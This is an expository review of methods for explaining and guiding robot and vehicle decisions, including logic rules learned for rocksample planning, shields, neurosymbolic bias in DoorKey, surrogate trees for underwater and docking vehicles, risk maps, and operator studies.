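The Verona researchers behind the lake-sampling boat have also tried to extract short logical rules from a robot's recorded decisions. The rules are meant to speed up the robot's planning and help people understand it. Most of this work uses rocksample, a simulated test problem. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) attributes the problem to Smith and Simmons (2004) and likens it to a robot's work on Mars.

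In rocksample, a robot moves one cell at a time on a square grid. It knows where the rocks are but not which ones are valuable. At each step it can move, collect the rock in its own cell, or check any rock with a sensor. The sensor's accuracy falls exponentially with distance, according to *DESPOT* (2016). The robot gains 10 points for collecting a valuable rock, loses 10 for collecting a worthless one, and gains 10 for leaving the grid on the east side. Moves and checks have no direct penalty, but they delay later rewards, which the Verona experiments discount by 5 per cent per step.

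### Planning by simulated look-ahead

The robot chooses its actions with partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), which tries out possible futures in a simulator before every step. It represents the robot's belief as a collection of possible worlds. If rock 1 is valuable in 70 worlds out of 100, the robot gives it a 70 per cent probability of being valuable. Each simulation works as follows:

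1. The planner picks one of these worlds at random and treats it as the true one.
2. It chooses a sequence of actions, guided by the results of earlier simulations.
3. When it reaches a situation it has not tried before, it continues with random actions.
4. It adds up the discounted rewards and updates the average return of each action it tried.

After thousands of simulations, the robot takes the first action with the highest average return. It then updates the possible worlds with its observations and plans again.

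In step 2, the planner picks the action with the highest score:

score = V + c × √(ln N / n)

V is the action's average return so far, n is the number of times the planner has tried it, and N is the number of simulations that have passed through this situation. The constant c determines how strongly the planner favours actions it has rarely tried. Suppose that c = 5 and N = 100. Going east has averaged 8 points over 60 tries, and checking a rock has averaged 6 points over 5 tries. Going east scores 9.4 and checking the rock scores 10.8, so the next simulation checks the rock.

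The number of possible futures grows quickly as a robot plans further ahead. A robot with 20 rocks to check has 26 actions, which can form almost 12 million five-step sequences. The planner can try only a small fraction of them, so it helps to know which actions are promising.

### From recorded decisions to rules

To find such actions, *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs* (Meli, Castellini and Farinelli, 2024) ran the planner 1,000 times on a 12 × 12 grid with four rocks and kept the 492 runs with above-average returns, which contained 8,487 decisions. Bianchi and colleagues report in a 2024 overview that fewer than 800 recorded runs are needed.

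A person first supplies the concepts that the rules may use, such as the distance and direction to each rock, the probability that it is valuable, and whether the robot has already collected it. A program then translates every decision into these concepts. For example, it might record that rock 1 is one step to the north and has an 80 per cent probability of being valuable, that rock 2 is two steps away and has a 50 per cent probability, and that the robot went north.

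Inductive logic programming searches for if-then rules that match such records. The rules should produce the action the robot took and exclude the ones it did not take. The learning program, ILASP, took about six minutes to search about 29,500 candidate rules, balancing the number of examples they explained against their length. An earlier study, *Learning Logic Specifications for Soft Policy Guidance in POMCP* (Mazzi, Meli and colleagues, 2023), found that the rules stopped changing once the program had 80 per cent of a similar set of examples.

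One of the learned rules is: collect the target rock if the robot is on it, has not collected it yet, and gives it at least a 90 per cent probability of being valuable. Two invented situations illustrate how it works:

- **The rock has a probability of 97 per cent.** The rule suggests collecting it, for an expected reward of 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 10 = 9.4. If a check at this distance is always right, checking first would yield 0.97 × 10 × 0.95 = 9.2.
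- **The rock has a probability of 80 per cent.** The rule does not apply, but another learned rule suggests a check. Collecting the rock at once would yield 6 points on average, while checking first would yield 7.6.

### How much searching the rules save

At the start of its search, the planner treats each action the rules suggest as if it had already tried that action 10 times with good results. Later, when it continues a simulation with random actions, it makes the suggested ones more likely. With four rocks there are ten actions, and the ordinary method gives each a 10 per cent chance. If the rules suggest checking one rock, the published weights raise the chance of that check to 14 per cent.

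On the training-size grid, the planner with rules needed 1,024 simulations per step to match the return it achieved with 32,768 simulations without them. Computing time fell by less, from about 1 second per step to 0.1 seconds, because applying the rules takes time.

The rules also worked on larger grids. On a 24 × 24 grid with four rocks, Mazzi and colleagues report almost double the return of the planner without rules. Meli and colleagues tested a 20 × 20 grid with 20 rocks, where the rules raised the average return from 9.83 to 13.99. Expert-written rules achieved 16.32 but took 34 seconds per step instead of 16. One of the expert-written rules limits how often the robot checks the same rock, which the learned rules cannot do because their concepts do not include past actions. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) extends the approach to actions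 that continue over several steps.

The benefit depends on the problem. Meli and colleagues also tested the rules in a maze game with only four actions, in which the agent collects food and avoids ghosts. The rules made no significant difference to the same planner in this game, probably because it had fewer actions to search through.

### Suggesting an action and forbidding one

The rules in these experiments are a soft bias, so the planner can still choose any action. Suppose a suggested action starts with 10 imaginary tries that averaged 20 points, but its true average is 5. After 990 real tries, the planner's estimate is (10 × 20 + 990 × 5)/1,000 = 5.15, so the imaginary tries have little effect by then.

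This limits the damage from bad rules. Mazzi and colleagues deliberately learned rules from runs with below-average returns, and separately from runs with far fewer simulations. On grids smaller than 18 × 18, these rules reduced the average return by less than 14 per cent. On the 24 × 24 grid, they increased it by about 50 per cent.

Because of this flexibility, a bias cannot enforce a safety limit. If a rule discourages crossing a steep slope but simulated returns are higher on the other side, the robot will cross it. A shield removes every action that breaks a rule. This is similar to the action masking on Lake Ypacaraí, except that a shield's rules can depend on the robot's beliefs as well as on a map. The Verona researchers have used a shield with this kind of planner to regulate the speed of a mobile robot. People specify the rules, and the program checks how well the planner's decisions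 comply with them.

A shield's safety is limited by the rule it enforces and the accuracy of the belief it uses. Suppose a rule allows full speed wherever the probability of an obstacle is below 5 per cent. A robot can obey this rule on 50 separate stretches, each with a 4 per cent probability of an obstacle, and still have an 87 per cent chance of meeting at least one obstacle at full speed.

The learned rocksample rules would make a poor shield because they leave about a quarter of the examples unexplained, so enforcing them would probably forbid many good decisions. They also describe only what the robot usually did. Meli and colleagues point out that learning a hard prohibition requires examples of forbidden behaviour, which normally come from an expert.

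### When rules from a small map mislead

Rules can also guide the training of a neural network. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) tests this in DoorKey, another simulated grid. The agent must pick up a key that matches the colour of a door, open the door and reach a goal. It can see at most a 7 × 7 area in front of it.

The rules came from earlier research on a 5 × 5 map with one key. They tell the agent to pick up the matching key, open the locked door, and go to the goal once the door is open. On a larger map, the agent may first have to search for these objects. Marzari and colleagues explain that the rules wrongly suggest heading for the goal through the open door, which discourages exploration.

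Veronese and colleagues therefore used the rules as a bias that weakens during training. When the agent explores, it is more likely to pick a suggested action. With five actions and one suggestion, their setting gives the suggested action a 50 per cent chance and each of the others 12.5 per cent. When the agent instead relies on its network, the program multiplies the estimated value of every action by a factor that is larger for suggested actions:

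| Stage of training | Suggested action (network value 0.50) | Other action (network value 0.60) | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 × 1.8 = 0.90 | 0.60 × 1.2 = 0.72 | Suggested |
| After 30% of training | 0.50 × 1.24 = 0.62 | 0.60 × 1.06 = 0.64 | Other |

(The factors follow from the published settings; the network values are invented.)

For comparison, Veronese and colleagues trained an agent with a reward machine, which gives extra reward for completing intermediate steps. On an 8 × 8 map with one key, all the methods did about equally well. With two or four keys, the agent with the bias earned more than twice the return of the agent without rules and clearly outperformed the agent with the reward machine. On a 16 × 16 map with one or two keys, only the agent with the bias achieved an acceptable return. With four keys, every method did badly.

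According to Marzari and colleagues, the bias works better than reward shaping because it is soft and gradually reduced. In reward shaping, the extra rewards become part of what the agent learns to maximise, so a misleading reward can keep affecting the agent throughout training.

The designer still has to decide how much to trust the rules, on a scale from 0 to 1. The main experiments used 0.8. Results got worse near 1, where the agent followed the imperfect rules too closely, and at 0.5 or below. At exactly 0.5, all actions get the same weight, so the rules have no effect.

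Multiplying the values would also cause problems on a boat that loses points for collisions, because its estimated values can fall below zero. DoorKey has no negative rewards. At the start of training, a suggested action with a value of −0.50 would drop to −0.90, while another with −0.60 would drop only to −0.72, so the boat would avoid the action that the multiplication was meant to favour. The lake-sampling boat would need a different method anyway, because its learning algorithm, PPO, does not choose actions by comparing such values. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) adapts rule guidance to PPO and again uses DoorKey.

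### How well the rules describe the robot

A rule can improve planning without accurately describing the planner. The rules learned from below-average runs still increased the return on the largest grid, so a higher return is weak evidence that the rules describe the planner accurately.

A more direct measure is the share of recorded examples that the rules explain. Mazzi and colleagues report just over 73 per cent overall. In the later study by Meli and colleagues, the share ranges from 57 per cent for moving east to 85 per cent for checking a rock. (The method uses these shares as measures of confidence in the rules, although one sentence in that study calls them the shares *not* explained.) The figures come from the same examples that produced the rules, so they do not show how well the rules would predict decisions on new maps.

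The examples also exclude the 508 runs with average or lower returns. Some of these runs may just have had few valuable rocks, but in others the robot probably made poor decisions. An operator who wants to know how the robot goes wrong would need those runs most.

Even short rules can be hard to interpret. Under one rule, the robot targets a rock if the rock is at most one step away or has a 70 to 80 per cent probability of being valuable. Taken literally, this excludes a rock three steps away with a probability of 95 per cent. Meli and colleagues summarise the rule as favouring rocks with a probability of at least 70 per cent, which makes more sense but is not what the program learned. Another rule lets the robot leave once it has collected at least 25 per cent of the rocks, if other conditions also hold. They summarise this as at least 25 per cent *uncollected*, which would allow the robot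 to leave before collecting any.

If the researchers can misread the rules, operators may too. Meli and colleagues judged the rules' readability by comparing them with the experts' hand-written ones, and their experiments measured planning performance, not people's understanding. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues proposed using such rules in an emergency to explain a water drone's behaviour to its crew on shore, but they had tried rule learning only in simulated tasks.

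The rules are also most likely to be wrong in an emergency. Rocksample has no hazards, but suppose the grid contained a crater and the robot made 40 of the 8,487 decisions beside it. If the rules got all 40 wrong, the share of decisions they explained would fall by less than half a percentage point. ILASP might leave out the exception to keep the rules short. If nobody had supplied distance to the crater as a concept, no rule could use it. An operator who relied on the resulting rules would expect the robot to behave beside the crater as it does everywhere else.

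## Explaining vehicle decisions to the people in charge of a mission

Logical rules can describe what a robot usually does, but an operator often wants to know why it made one unexpected move. For example, an operator on shore might see an underwater vehicle leave its route and head for the surface. The vehicle may only need a satellite position before carrying on, or something may have gone wrong. Underwater links are slow and unreliable, so the operator may receive no explanation. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, warn that such surprises reduce trust and can lead operators to interrupt missions unnecessarily.

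Their project was a collaboration between Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh and SeeByte, which develops control software for marine vehicles. The two had already built a chat interface that let users ask what a vehicle was doing and why. For that interface, Chiyah Garcia, Laskov and colleagues (2018) asked an expert to explain the vehicle's behaviour aloud during a mission and built a model from the explanations (*Explain Yourself*). The 2022 method learns from recorded data instead, so developers can update it more easily when the vehicle's software changes.

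### From a decision tree to a sentence

The program records the vehicle's state (such as its battery level, location, speed and objectives) and its behaviour at that moment, such as surveying or avoiding an obstacle. A learning algorithm then finds the question about the state that best separates the behaviours, divides the records by the answer, and repeats the process within each group. This produces a decision tree in which every path of questions and answers ends in a behaviour. The tree is a surrogate model, which imitates the vehicle's software but does not steer the vehicle.

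During a mission, the program follows the tree using the latest data. It stores the resulting behaviour, its cause and the time, and a language program turns these into a sentence.

Gavriilidis and colleagues use surfacing for a position fix as one of their examples, and some invented numbers show how it could work. Suppose the vehicle estimates its position from its speed and heading, with an error that grows by 1 per cent of the distance travelled. Its software sends it to the surface when the error passes 15 m, which happens after 1.5 km. The path through the tree might be:

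1. Is the vehicle carrying out a plan? Yes.
2. Has it found an obstacle? No.
3. Is its position error above 15 m? Yes, so it surfaces for a fix.

When the vehicle surfaces for a GPS fix, the program stores "GPS fix, position error above 15 m, 14:32" and tells the operator that the vehicle is surfacing because its position error is above 15 m. This gives the operator a reason to wait for the fix instead of aborting the mission.

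The operator can also ask what the vehicle would have done with an error of 10 m. The program changes that one value and follows the tree again. The answer to question 3 becomes no, and the path ends in "continue to the next waypoint". Such an answer is right only if the tree matches the vehicle's software in the imagined situation as well as the real one.

### Accuracy on the river

Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, tested a later version on two surface vehicles. They fitted the tree to 5,056 records from ten simulated missions. The tree had five inputs, and its output was one of six behaviours: waiting, transit, survey, holding position, following a replanned route or avoiding an obstacle. This version could not have explained the example above, because surfacing was not one of the six behaviours and none of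 the inputs measured the position error.

In cross-validation on the simulated data, the tree predicted the right behaviour for 89.8 per cent of the records. A neural network was about as accurate, at 89.9 per cent. In a trial on the Charles River in Boston, the tree was right for 99 per cent of 1,331 records. But the vehicles never had to hold position in this trial, one of the behaviours the tree had confused with others in simulation.

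In all the remaining errors, about 13 records, the tree confused survey with transit. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that it lacked an input showing when the vehicle switched between the two. These errors matter because operators are most likely to ask for an explanation just after a switch. In a mission with 500 records and ten changes of behaviour, a tree that was wrong only in the first record after each change would be 98 per cent accurate, but its first explanation of each new behaviour would be false.

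One of the four published examples is false in this way. The vehicle had already begun its survey, but the value of a progress input led the tree to the wrong behaviour. The program also calculated Shapley values, a common way of dividing the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The tree had used three inputs, but the Shapley values gave all the credit to one of them, the current objective. The operator could therefore receive the wrong behaviour and an incomplete account of how the tree reached it.

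The software explained in this work combined a deterministic program that follows the mission plan with a reactive one that weighs competing behaviours. Neither program learned its behaviour by reinforcement. The method needs only the vehicle's states and behaviours, so developers could also apply it to a learned policy, though a network's continuous thruster commands would be much harder to imitate than six named behaviours.

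The project also has only an informal evaluation and no formal user study. Some evidence comes from MIRIAM, a related chat interface for underwater vehicles. According to *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018), using MIRIAM beside a chart display was associated with better situation awareness, or operators' grasp of what was happening. Early prototypes answered factual questions, such as how fast the vehicle was going, and a later one added explanations. The benefit may therefore have come from easier access to data rather than from explanations.

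### A docking policy with a formula in every leaf

*Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2021) explains the policy of a neural network trained to dock a ship in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The network was trained with PPO, the algorithm also used for the lake-sampling boat. It can start docking from up to 400 m from the berth. Its nine inputs describe the ship's position, heading, speed and nearest obstacle. It sets the force and angle of two stern thrusters and the force of a sideways bow thruster.

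An ordinary decision tree gives one fixed answer at each leaf, the end point of a path through the tree. In a linear model tree, each leaf instead contains a formula that computes a weighted sum of the inputs. The tree finds the leaf for the current situation, and that leaf's formula predicts the network's command.

The formula also shows how much each input contributed. For input i with weight w and value x, the attribution is:

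attribution of i = wᵢxᵢ / (sum of |wx| over all inputs)

Suppose the leaf for the ship's current situation contains this invented formula for the force of one stern thruster, in kilonewtons:

force = 5 + 0.2 × distance to berth − 12 × forward speed + 0.3 × distance to obstacle

With the berth 60 m away, a speed of 1.5 m/s and an obstacle at 20 m, the force is 5 + 12 − 18 + 6 = 5 kN. The three contributions have a total size of 36, so the attributions are:

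| Input | Contribution | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to berth | +12 kN | +33% |
| Forward speed | −18 kN | −50% |
| Distance to obstacle | +6 kN | +17% |

The ship's speed therefore had the largest influence, and it reduced the thrust.

The calculation leaves out the constant 5 and the questions that led to the leaf, a weakness that Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose another leaf applies whenever an obstacle is closer than 15 m, and its formula is "force = −20 kN". The obstacle is the reason for the reverse thrust, but the formula contains no inputs, so a seafarer would get no explanation when one was most useful.

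### What the trees lost

Gjærum and colleagues compared three trees. They built one by testing every input at every split, which gave 467 leaves. For the other two, they made the algorithm consider position and heading first, then obstacles, then speed. This order resembles the way a guidance system works, and it produced smaller and more accurate trees. The average differences from the network's commands were:

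| Tree | Force, one stern thruster | Angle, same thruster | Force, bow thruster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 467 leaves, any order | 11.85 kN | 7.9° | 3.84 kN |
| 100 leaves, fixed order | 4.57 kN | 3.4° | 1.77 kN |
| 312 leaves, fixed order | 3.55 kN | 2.5° | 1.30 kN |

The stern thruster's force can vary by 170 kN, so an average error of 3.55 kN is only about 2 per cent of its range. But the standard deviation of the error is 7.78 kN, more than twice the average, so some errors must be much larger.

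Gjærum and colleagues also let the trees steer the simulated ship. On a route close to the edge of the harbour, the network docked but all three trees failed. On another difficult route, the two smaller trees succeeded according to the text, but all three failed according to the figure caption. The 312-leaf tree docked from other starting points, but its small average error was not enough for it to replace the network everywhere. If the tree could have replaced the network, the attributions would have been certain to be correct, because the tree would have been choosing the commands itself.

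The best tree is also too large for a person to read as a summary of the policy. It has 312 leaves with five formulas each, 1,560 in total, though it can still explain single commands.

### One display for developers, another for seafarers

Gjærum and colleagues designed two displays because a developer can study a simulated run for as long as necessary, while a seafarer may have only seconds to decide whether to take over.

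The developer's display plots every input, command and attribution over the whole run. Shading marks the difference between the network's command and the tree's, so the developer can see where the explanation is unreliable.

The seafarer's display draws the thruster forces on a picture of the ship and reduces the attributions to four: distance to the berth, speed, obstacles and heading. The program calculates these by adding up the absolute values of the attributions for all five commands, so in the example above, the seafarer could see that speed was important but not that it had reduced the thrust. A seafarer under pressure could also easily misread a high value for speed as meaning that the ship is going fast.

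Gjærum and colleagues describe no equivalent of the shading for the seafarer's display, although the seafarer has more need of a warning when the tree and the network disagree. They did not test either display on its intended users, but recommend doing so.

### Using explanations to look for safety faults

Attributions for one command cannot show a developer where else a policy is dangerous. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) combine explanations of single decisions with a map of the whole policy. They train two extra networks on recorded runs, one to estimate the future reward after an action and the other to estimate its risk, meaning the future cost of breaking safety limits. If a collision has a cost of 1, each step discounts later costs by 10 per cent, and the policy is certain to crash five steps from now, the risk is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

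To make the map, a program groups similar states and draws an arrow for each action that leads from one group to another. It labels every group with its average reward and risk. If the system includes a separate safety policy, the arrows also show whether that policy or the ordinary one usually chose the action.

But an average can hide a dangerous state. Suppose a group contains nine states with a risk of 0.02 and one with a risk of 0.9. The average is 0.11, so the group looks fairly safe, although one of its states is likely to end in a crash.

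Developers can use the map to decide where to attack the policy. They force it to take bad actions in high-risk states, then draw a second map and compare the two. In a simulated navigation task, attacks at a rate of 50 per cent reduced the agent's safety by about 72 per cent. Shefin and colleagues then added a shield that hands control to a safety policy whenever the estimated risk passes a threshold. This greatly improved safety without retraining the original policy. But the map and the shield rely on the same risk network, so if it underestimates the danger of a state, the state will look safe on the map and the shield will not activate.

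The maps were also poor at predicting individual actions. They correctly predicted 63.4 per cent of the original agent's actions, 42.8 per cent of its actions under attack, and only 32 to 34 per cent of the actions of agents with added safety methods. According to the paper's introduction, the risk estimates had an error of less than 33.5 per cent, but the results show this for only one of the five agents. The other four had errors of 43 to 63 per cent.

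### What 270 participants understood

Shefin and colleagues recruited 270 students and online participants. Each participant watched videos of an agent and received one of three explanations: values for single decisions, a map without the values, or the two combined. They then answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
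|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Map | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Combined | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The map helped participants understand the unprotected agents better than the values for single decisions did. Adding those values to the map made no difference for these agents. For the protected ones, it raised correct answers from 199 to 209 out of 270, a difference that chance could easily explain. The overall averages imply that, for one agent, about 67.8 per cent of answers were correct with the map alone. A more detailed table gives this figure as 40.2 per cent, against 78.9 per cent for the combined version, which makes the benefit of adding the values look much larger.

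Participants also had to pick the safer of two agents. On average, 84 per cent chose correctly with the map and 81 per cent with the combined version. The results mainly support the map, although Shefin and colleagues conclude that their combined explanation works best. Every group received some explanation, so the study cannot show how much any explanation helped compared with watching the videos alone. The participants were not operators, and none had to decide in real time whether to stop a vehicle.

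### Looking inside an underwater policy

Developers can also examine the network itself. In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (April 2026) studied a policy that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards a chosen species, such as a crab, a shell or an octopus. One network handles every species, and extra inputs specify which one to find.

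Liu and colleagues gave each connection in the network a switch. For each species, a training program turned off as many connections as it could while keeping the network's estimates of future reward close to the originals. The connections left on formed the subnetwork for that task. About a third of the connections were unnecessary for every species. Of the rest, 98.2 per cent were in every subnetwork, and only 1.45 per cent were in just one. About 85 per cent of these task-specific connections came from the inputs that identify the species.

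That last result partly follows from how the inputs work. When the vehicle is looking for a crab, the crab input is 1 and all the other species inputs are 0. A connection from the shell input then multiplies its weight by 0, so the program can turn it off without changing anything. The connection matters only when the vehicle is looking for a shell, so the method will tend to label it as specific to that task, whatever else the network has learned.

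The high degree of sharing also needs cautious interpretation, because the full network had not learned the underwater task well and performed about equally for every species. Liu and colleagues plan to randomly remove connections from the species inputs to check how important they are.

The method mainly serves developers. If they can find the connections for one species, they may be able to edit those connections or add a new species without retraining the whole network. An operator who wants to know why the vehicle has turned left would learn nothing useful from a list of connections. Liu and colleagues hope that subnetworks can reveal how a policy fails, but they have not tested this with operators.

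### An alarm without a cause

Operators can also get warnings of abnormal behaviour from the detector that Bianchi and colleagues tested on data from their boats. It uses a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the boat is always in one of several states, such as cruising or turning, that the detector cannot observe directly. The model learns from normal missions which readings are typical of each state and how the boat moves between states.

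During a mission, the detector infers the current state and compares the latest readings with the ones it expects. It measures the difference with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and never exceeds 1. For a single sensor whose readings follow two normal distributions with the same spread, the distance is:

H = √(1 − exp(−d²/8))

d is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a cruising boat's motors normally draw 10 A with a standard deviation of 1 A. If the recent average is 10.5 A, H is 0.18. At 13 A, H is 0.82, so a program with a threshold of 0.6 would raise an alarm.

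The motors may be drawing more current because weed has wrapped around a propeller, the boat is fighting a strong headwind, or the current sensor is faulty. The operator might fetch the boat in one case and leave it alone in another, but the distance from the training data is the same in all three. The alarm could also go off during a safe manoeuvre that never occurred in the training data, and it would not go off if the boat steered towards an undetected rock while its readings were normal.

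Bianchi and colleagues also describe a method for finding the source of an anomaly. It learns how strongly each pair of readings is normally related after accounting for the other readings, then checks which relationships have changed. On the boat, for example, a given thruster command usually produces a certain speed. If that relationship weakens while the others stay the same, the propeller is a likely cause.

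This method raised no false alarms on data from Pepper, an indoor service robot, and achieved an F1 score of 95 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for neural networks. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies detected, so a score of 95 per cent with no false alarms implies that the method missed about one anomaly in ten. Even a correct diagnosis explains only what has changed in the vehicle. If the policy then turns the vehicle towards the shore, the operator needs a separate explanation for the turn.

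### A convincing explanation can be wrong

A more basic objection to surrogate models is that a tree can give the same commands as the network for different reasons. Suppose a docking network sets its thrust to 0.5 kN for every metre to the nearest obstacle. In the training runs, the nearest obstacle is always the quay at the berth, so the distance to the obstacle equals the distance to the berth. A tree that uses the distance to the berth will match the network perfectly in these runs, with both giving 20 kN at 40 m.

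Now another boat moors 10 m from the ship, while the berth is still 40 m away. The network reduces the thrust to 5 kN, but the tree predicts 20 kN. A seafarer who relied on an explanation based on the tree would have expected the wrong response to an obstacle. The explanation would have sounded sensible, because ships slow down as they approach a berth.

Developers can detect this error by changing one input at a time and comparing the two models. In the example, they would move the obstacle but not the berth. They can also report accuracy separately for situations close to hazards and for moments when the behaviour changes. Because the tree runs alongside the network, the program could withhold an explanation whenever their commands differ too much. None of these checks proves that the tree gives the right reasons, but they would catch errors that are hidden in an overall average.

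Another approach is to use a policy that people can read directly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and lists 54 works on policies that are understandable by design and 34 on surrogates. The readable policies include rules, equations and decision trees, and an explanation taken from one describes the policy that actually controls the vehicle. The count of 54 somewhat overstates the work on readable policies, since 20 of the 54 divide a task among several policies and only 12 of those 20 focus on making them understandable.

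A readable policy must also be good enough to steer the vehicle, and on some routes the docking trees were not. A person can follow a tree with 15 leaves but not one with 312, and even the short logical rules learned from the sampling robot were easy to misread.

### Explanations taken from the planner's own costs

A conventional planner that compares its options by adding up separate costs can avoid the problem of a surrogate. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a planner, with no reinforcement learning, for collision avoidance at sea. The planner simulates a range of changes in speed and course and picks the one with the lowest total cost.

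The explanation compares the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative that a seafarer might expect. With some invented costs, the comparison could look like this:

| Cost | Turn right (proposed) | Turn left |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 30 |
| Breaking the traffic rules | 0 | 10 |
| Leaving the planned course | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 45 |

The program finds the penalty with the largest reduction, here 28 points for collision risk, and converts it into a measure that seafarers use. It might report that the ship would pass the other vessel at 300 m after a right turn and at 80 m after a left turn. The program simulates the traffic ahead and presents the explanation before the manoeuvre begins, so that the supervisor has time to read it.

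These comparisons use the costs that determined the planner's choice, so they cannot misstate the basis for that choice the way a surrogate can. But the program only compares costs on which the proposed manoeuvre does better. In the example, it would leave out the fact that the left turn stays closer to the planned course. A supervisor deciding whether to reject a manoeuvre also needs to know the strongest reason against it.

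The costs can also be wrong if the planner has missed a vessel or misjudged its position. An explanation can help if it shows what the vehicle has assumed. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) describes a drone interface that always showed the drone's belief, even when it was false. In one test video, a drone mistakes an object on the ground for a person and starts to track it. An operator who reads that the drone is following a person can check the object and correct the mistake.

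### Whether operators intervene better

An accurate explanation does not necessarily improve an operator's decisions. Jose and colleagues tested their explanations with four experienced marine officers, who accepted or declined the planner's proposal in each of four simulated encounters. The explanations seemed to help the officers understand the planner's goals, and were most valuable when several vessels were involved. However, they could increase the officers' workload. Jose and colleagues suggest giving explanations on demand or only in situations that need them.

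The study was exploratory, and its 16 decisions are not enough to show whether the officers made fewer mistakes. None of the encounters involved a risk of running aground, and the planner had the exact position of every other vessel.

A stronger test would give some operators explanations and others only the usual data, and would include both justified detours and real faults. Suppose operators without explanations abort 40 per cent of missions that should continue, and explanations halve that rate. Researchers would need about 82 decisions on such missions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more if each operator makes several decisions.

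The researchers would also have to count the faults that operators miss. Suppose explanations reduce unnecessary interruptions from 40 to 20 in 100 sound missions, but raise the number of missed faults from 1 to 5 in 20 faulty ones. The operators would interrupt 20 fewer sound missions but leave four more vehicles in danger. To test whether the explanations cause such misses, the researchers should make some of them wrong on purpose, as a surrogate sometimes is, and check whether the operators notice.
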